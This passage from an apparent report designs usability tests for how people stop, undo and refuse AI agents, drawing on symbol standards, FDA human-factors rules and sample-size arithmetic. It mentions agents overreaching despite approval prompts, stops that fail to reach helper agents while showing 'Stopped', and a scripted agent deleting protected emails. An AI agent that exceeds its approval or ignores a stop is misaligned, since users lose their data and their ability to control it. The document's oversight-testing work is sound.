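People can rate only what they noticed, so asking them how satisfied they were or how much control they felt they had would be cheaper but could miss failures. If a stop fails to reach a helper agent and the screen still shows "Stopped", the user may give the control five out of five. Yan's participants reported similarly high control with all three approval designs, although one design let more overreach through.

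A rating of the result can also miss users' complaints about how the agent got there. Pochampally and colleagues found that students regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they rated its output as successful.

Interviews still help explain errors if the tester watches first and asks questions afterward. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advises testers to ask about each error in neutral words, such as "How did that happen?" The FDA warns that someone may make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints. It also rules out asking participants to think aloud during the final test, because people don't normally use a device that way.

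None of the experiments by Yan, by Hossain and colleagues, or by Pochampally and colleagues measured how long people take to stop an agent or undo its work.

### Established tests and their pass marks

#### Symbols

ISO 9186-1, *Graphical symbols* (2014), describes how to test whether people understand a symbol. Each person sees one version of the symbol, with a few words or a photograph showing where it would appear, and answers the question "What do you think this symbol means?" If the symbol calls for action, they also say what they should do. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

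Vague answers are weak evidence of understanding. *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), written for a set of American safety symbols, gives "gears and hand" as an example of a poor answer because it describes the picture, not the danger. For an agent's stop icon, "it stops it" would be similarly weak. A good answer would mention that the agent takes no further actions and that its earlier actions are not undone.

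The protocol's pass mark comes from a draft of ANSI Z535.3, the American standard for safety symbols. At least 85 percent of people must answer correctly, and no more than 5 percent may make a critical confusion, a mistake that could put someone in danger. For a stop icon, a critical confusion might be thinking that pressing it also restores whatever the agent has deleted.

The usual international pass mark is lower, at about 67 percent. *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* attributes it to ISO 3864, a standard for safety signs, but *Pictograms for safer medication handling by health care workers* attributes it to ISO 9186-1. The second attribution is doubtful because, under ISO 9186-1, the body that adopts a symbol sets the score.

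Many standard signs fall short of both the 67 and 85 percent comprehension marks. The fiberboard study tested 22 signs on factory employees. Thirteen signs reached 67 percent and five passed 85, even though the employees chose from a list of meanings, which is usually easier than explaining a sign unaided. Fewer than half of the employees recognized the sign for a door that slides to the left. In *A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension*, "No smoking" was the only sign to reach both marks. So a committee that adopts an icon for agents can't assume people will understand it.

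These tests are cheap and work well for choosing icons and words early in the design. But participants see each symbol alone on a page and have plenty of time, so a high score doesn't show that they could find it on a crowded screen while an agent is deleting their email.

#### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices have to test the whole product. The main international standard, IEC 62366-1, covers designing devices that people can use safely. Regulators that rely on it don't specify how many people should take part in the tests, according to *What is an appropriate sample size?*, but the FDA expects at least 15 from each distinct group of users. Professionals and lay users count as separate groups, as do children and adults.

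The FDA set that number in its 2016 guidance. In August it published a revised version, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). The revision mostly changed definitions and paperwork and kept the core expectations for testing, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

Participants have to attempt every critical task, one where an error could cause serious harm. For an agent, these would include stopping it, recovering deleted files and refusing a payment. The company defines success for each task beforehand and can't normally use its own employees as participants. Participants get no training if buyers will get none. Failing to find a vital control counts as an error, and the testers also record close calls, in which someone makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm.

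The FDA expects the test to reveal no errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could reduce, but it sets no minimum success rate. A company that finds such an error can't just promise clearer instructions, because the FDA wants data showing that the new instructions work. Under that rule, an agent maker couldn't fix a hard-to-find stop button just by adding a paragraph to its help page.

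In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, which is close to the problem with agents, a user means to pause an alarm but turns it off permanently because he confuses the two controls. The FDA suggests following the international standard for alarms and avoiding the word "silence", which has had different meanings on different equipment. "Always allow" has likewise had different meanings in different agents.

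#### Schoolchildren with defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator delivers an electric shock to someone in cardiac arrest. Like an agent's stop control, it has to work for a frightened person who may never have used one. In a 1999 study at the University of Washington, sixth-graders in mock emergencies took 90 seconds on average to deliver the shock, compared with 67 seconds for trained professionals.

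The children had one minute of instruction, according to Clinica's *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly*, and CBS News reported that it covered how to remove the electrode pads and where to place them. Contemporary Pediatrics' *The Shocking Truth* therefore exaggerates slightly when it calls them untrained. Most people spend less than a minute learning how to stop an agent.

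Tests of agent controls would benefit from the same comparison with professionals. If lay users take 12 seconds to stop an agent and software engineers take 4, the design depends on knowledge that lay users lack. If both take 12, the control is probably hard for everyone. But the children knew there was an emergency and which device they needed, whereas an agent's user has to notice the problem first. The study also included only 15 children, too few to show that failures would be rare.

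### What a perfect score proves

Suppose 15 people try to stop an agent and all succeed. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* people in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a score only one time in 20. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

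highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| People tested, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Even if 15 out of 15 people use a control correctly in a test, almost one user in five could still fail with it. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes 299 people without a single failure. If one of them fails, the tester needs 473 people in total to support the same claim. Even 1 percent is a lot for a popular product. If a million people each had to stop an agent once a year, 10,000 of them would fail.

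The 299 attempts have to come from different people, because someone who has tried once knows where the button is. Fifteen people who each try 20 times make 300 attempts, but only 15 of those are first attempts.

A sample of 15 users still suits the FDA's purpose, which is to find problems, not to measure how common they are. The FDA relies on a 2003 study of 60 software users by Laura Faulkner, in which random samples of 15 revealed 97 percent of the known problems on average and never less than 90 percent. Samples of five revealed 86 percent on average, but one revealed only 55 percent. These figures depend on the software and on how often each problem occurs. A problem that affects one user in ten has a 79 percent chance of affecting at least one person in a group of 15, but the chance is only 14 percent for a problem that affects one user in 100.

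An agent maker could therefore test 15 people from each group, fix what goes wrong and repeat. It would need the larger numbers only to advertise or certify a failure rate.

### A test of transfer between products

A product can pass all these tests even if its controls are in the opposite place from a competitor's. To find out whether products' controls should match, researchers would have to teach people to use one agent and then test them on another. The following design is an illustration with assumed numbers.

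Everyone takes the test on the same agent, product B. The groups differ only in what they used before.

| Group | What people learn first |
|---|---|
| Matching | Product A, with its controls named and placed as in B |
| Differing | Product A, with other names and places |
| No earlier agent | A chatbot that can't act, for the same amount of time |

One layout might be better than the other, which would distort the comparison. To prevent this, half of each group should use product B in one layout and half in the other. Product A's layout should then match B's or differ from it, depending on the group. The controls must do the same things in both layouts.

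The third group shows why any difference arises. If the differing group does worse than people who have never used an agent, their old habits are interfering, as they did for the Beech pilots. If those two groups do equally well and the matching group does better, inconsistent controls keep people from benefiting from their practice but don't mislead them. If all three groups perform about the same, the case for uniform names and positions is weak, and a standards body should focus on what the controls do.

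A fourth group could learn a version of A whose controls look the same as B's but behave differently. For example, A's "Undo" might restore deleted files while B's restores only the conversation. If this group lost more files than the differing group, that would support standardizing behavior before appearance.

#### Who takes part

Participants should be adults of varied ages and education levels who have never worked in software. Researchers should ask which agents and chatbots they already use, because someone who has pressed ChatGPT's square stop icon for years brings that habit to the test. Randomly assigning people within each level of experience would spread such habits evenly across the groups.

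Results for older people need a separate analysis. The 1991 symbol protocol singles them out because earlier research found that they had more trouble understanding symbols. About a third of the participants could be 65 or older, assigned at random within that age group.

People who use screen readers, which turn the contents of a screen into speech or braille, need a different version of the test. For a blind user, a layout consists of the names the software announces, the order in which it reads out the controls, and the keyboard shortcuts, so the test should match or vary these instead of screen position. Participants should use their own computers with their usual settings, since an unfamiliar screen reader would slow them down for reasons unrelated to the agent. Recruiting hundreds of participants would be hard. A separate test with at least 15 people per layout could find the worst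 barriers but couldn't establish a failure rate.

#### The surprise

During the first week, participants use product A in five 20-minute sessions. Each session includes ordinary reasons to stop the agent, undo a step and refuse a request, so the movements become familiar. The test takes place at least a day after the last session. The FDA recommends a gap like this because people forget some of what they learn.

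Participants then receive product B without instructions and ask it to tidy an inbox. After 15 uneventful minutes, it starts deleting one email per second from the landlord, whose emails participants were told to keep. A participant succeeds by halting the agent within ten seconds of the first deletion appearing on the screen, a limit the researchers have to set in advance. The researchers then ask the participant to restore the deleted emails, which tests undo, and to explain what happened to them.

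The most informative detail is where participants reach first. Reaching for the spot where product A had its stop button, and finding something else there, is direct evidence of negative transfer, whereas a slow response alone could have many causes.

The refusal test needs separate participants, because anyone who has just watched an agent delete the wrong letters will be suspicious of its next request. These participants would book a trip with product B and answer a series of approval prompts, all reasonable except one for a nonrefundable ticket to the wrong city. The researchers would count how many participants refuse that ticket, how many press "Allow" while meaning to refuse, and how many also refuse the reasonable requests.

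#### How many people

The number of participants needed depends on how big a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose 30 percent of the differing group fail to stop the agent in time, compared with 15 percent of the matching group. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, the test needs about 121 people in each group, or 363 for all three. A separate refusal test of the same size brings the total to 726. If a fifth of the participants drop out during the week of practice, the researchers have to recruit about 910.

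Detecting smaller effects takes many more people. If the failure rates were 20 and 15 percent, each group would need about 906 people. Hossain and colleagues' groups of 20 were too small even with 12 decisions from each person, and in this test each person gives only one surprised response.

By the same calculation, a test with 40 older people in each group would reliably detect only gaps of about 28 percentage points or more, such as 43 percent versus 15 percent.

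### What makes agents hard to test

#### Behavior varies between runs

An agent given the same request twice may take different steps, whereas a defibrillator works the same way each time. One participant might see the landlord's letters disappear after a minute, while another might never see it. Automatic classification adds to the variation. When Yan had an AI model classify ten ambiguous tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels from one run to the next. A product that relied on such labels could ask for approval the first time an action came up and run the same action without asking the next time.

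The remedy is a scripted agent, which shows the real interface but makes a fixed series of tool calls at fixed times, so that everyone faces the same emergency. A script shows only what people do, not whether the real stop works, so the real harness needs its own test without people. The same formula applies to that test. If all 100 of the example standard's random stops succeeded, that would show only that fewer than about 3 percent fail. A computer can easily run more, and 2,995 stops without a failure would lower the limit to 0.1 percent. The trials should cover different tasks and network conditions, because repeating one easy stop would show very little about whether the others work.

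#### Products change constantly

By the time researchers publish a test of an agent, its maker may have renamed a mode or replaced the model. Retesting everything after every update would be impractical. The FDA lets a company that modifies a medical device retest only the parts of its use that the change affects.

The FDA's rules for what to submit work in a similar way. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) describes three categories. Some modified devices need only a conclusion and a short summary. Others need an explanation of why the change creates no new critical tasks and affects no existing ones. The rest need a full report with test results.

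Agent makers could sort their updates the same way. A new color scheme for the settings page might need only a note. A new connection to a calendar might need a written explanation and another run of the automated stop tests. If a company moves the stop button, renames "Needs approval" or changes a default, it should test the controls with people again, including some who know the old version, because their old habits will mislead them. A new model may also need testing with people, even if the screen looks the same, because it may work faster and leave users less time to react.

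#### Simulated losses don't frighten people

Participants know a test inbox isn't theirs, just as the schoolchildren knew they weren't treating a real patient. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. People with something to lose might read prompts more carefully, but panic might make them slower to find a button.

Researchers can make the test more realistic by giving participants something modest to lose. They could put a $20 bonus in the test account and have the agent start spending it, or ask participants to arrange photographs for half an hour and then have the agent start deleting them. Everyone should get the full bonus afterwards, whatever they did. Ordinary distractions, such as a phone call during the task, also add realism.

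Tests can't reproduce the fear of losing 15 years of family photographs, so companies should also study real use. With users' consent, they could log how often people press "Stop" and then also type "stop", which suggests that they didn't believe the button had worked. But companies can't tell from logs what users intended or which users never found the control.

#### A rehearsed emergency is no longer a surprise

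Participants who know they are testing a stop button will look for it. The researchers therefore have to describe the study as one about tidying an inbox and reveal its real purpose only at the end. An ethics board should approve the deception. The researchers should tell participants beforehand that they are withholding some details, and let them withdraw their data after learning the real purpose.

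The transfer test relies on surprise, so each person can take it only once. The FDA likewise recommends a single session per person when testing defibrillators for public use, because a second attempt would not show how someone would respond in a real emergency. This is the main reason the transfer test needs hundreds of people instead of a few dozen who repeat it.

A week of practice also can't reproduce the months that may pass before a user first needs to stop an agent urgently. A company could come closer by asking customers to sign up for drills in the product they already use. Months later, when most no longer expected a drill, the agent would appear to delete a folder, and the company would record what they did. The company would have to reveal the drill within seconds, before anyone rushed to unplug a computer.
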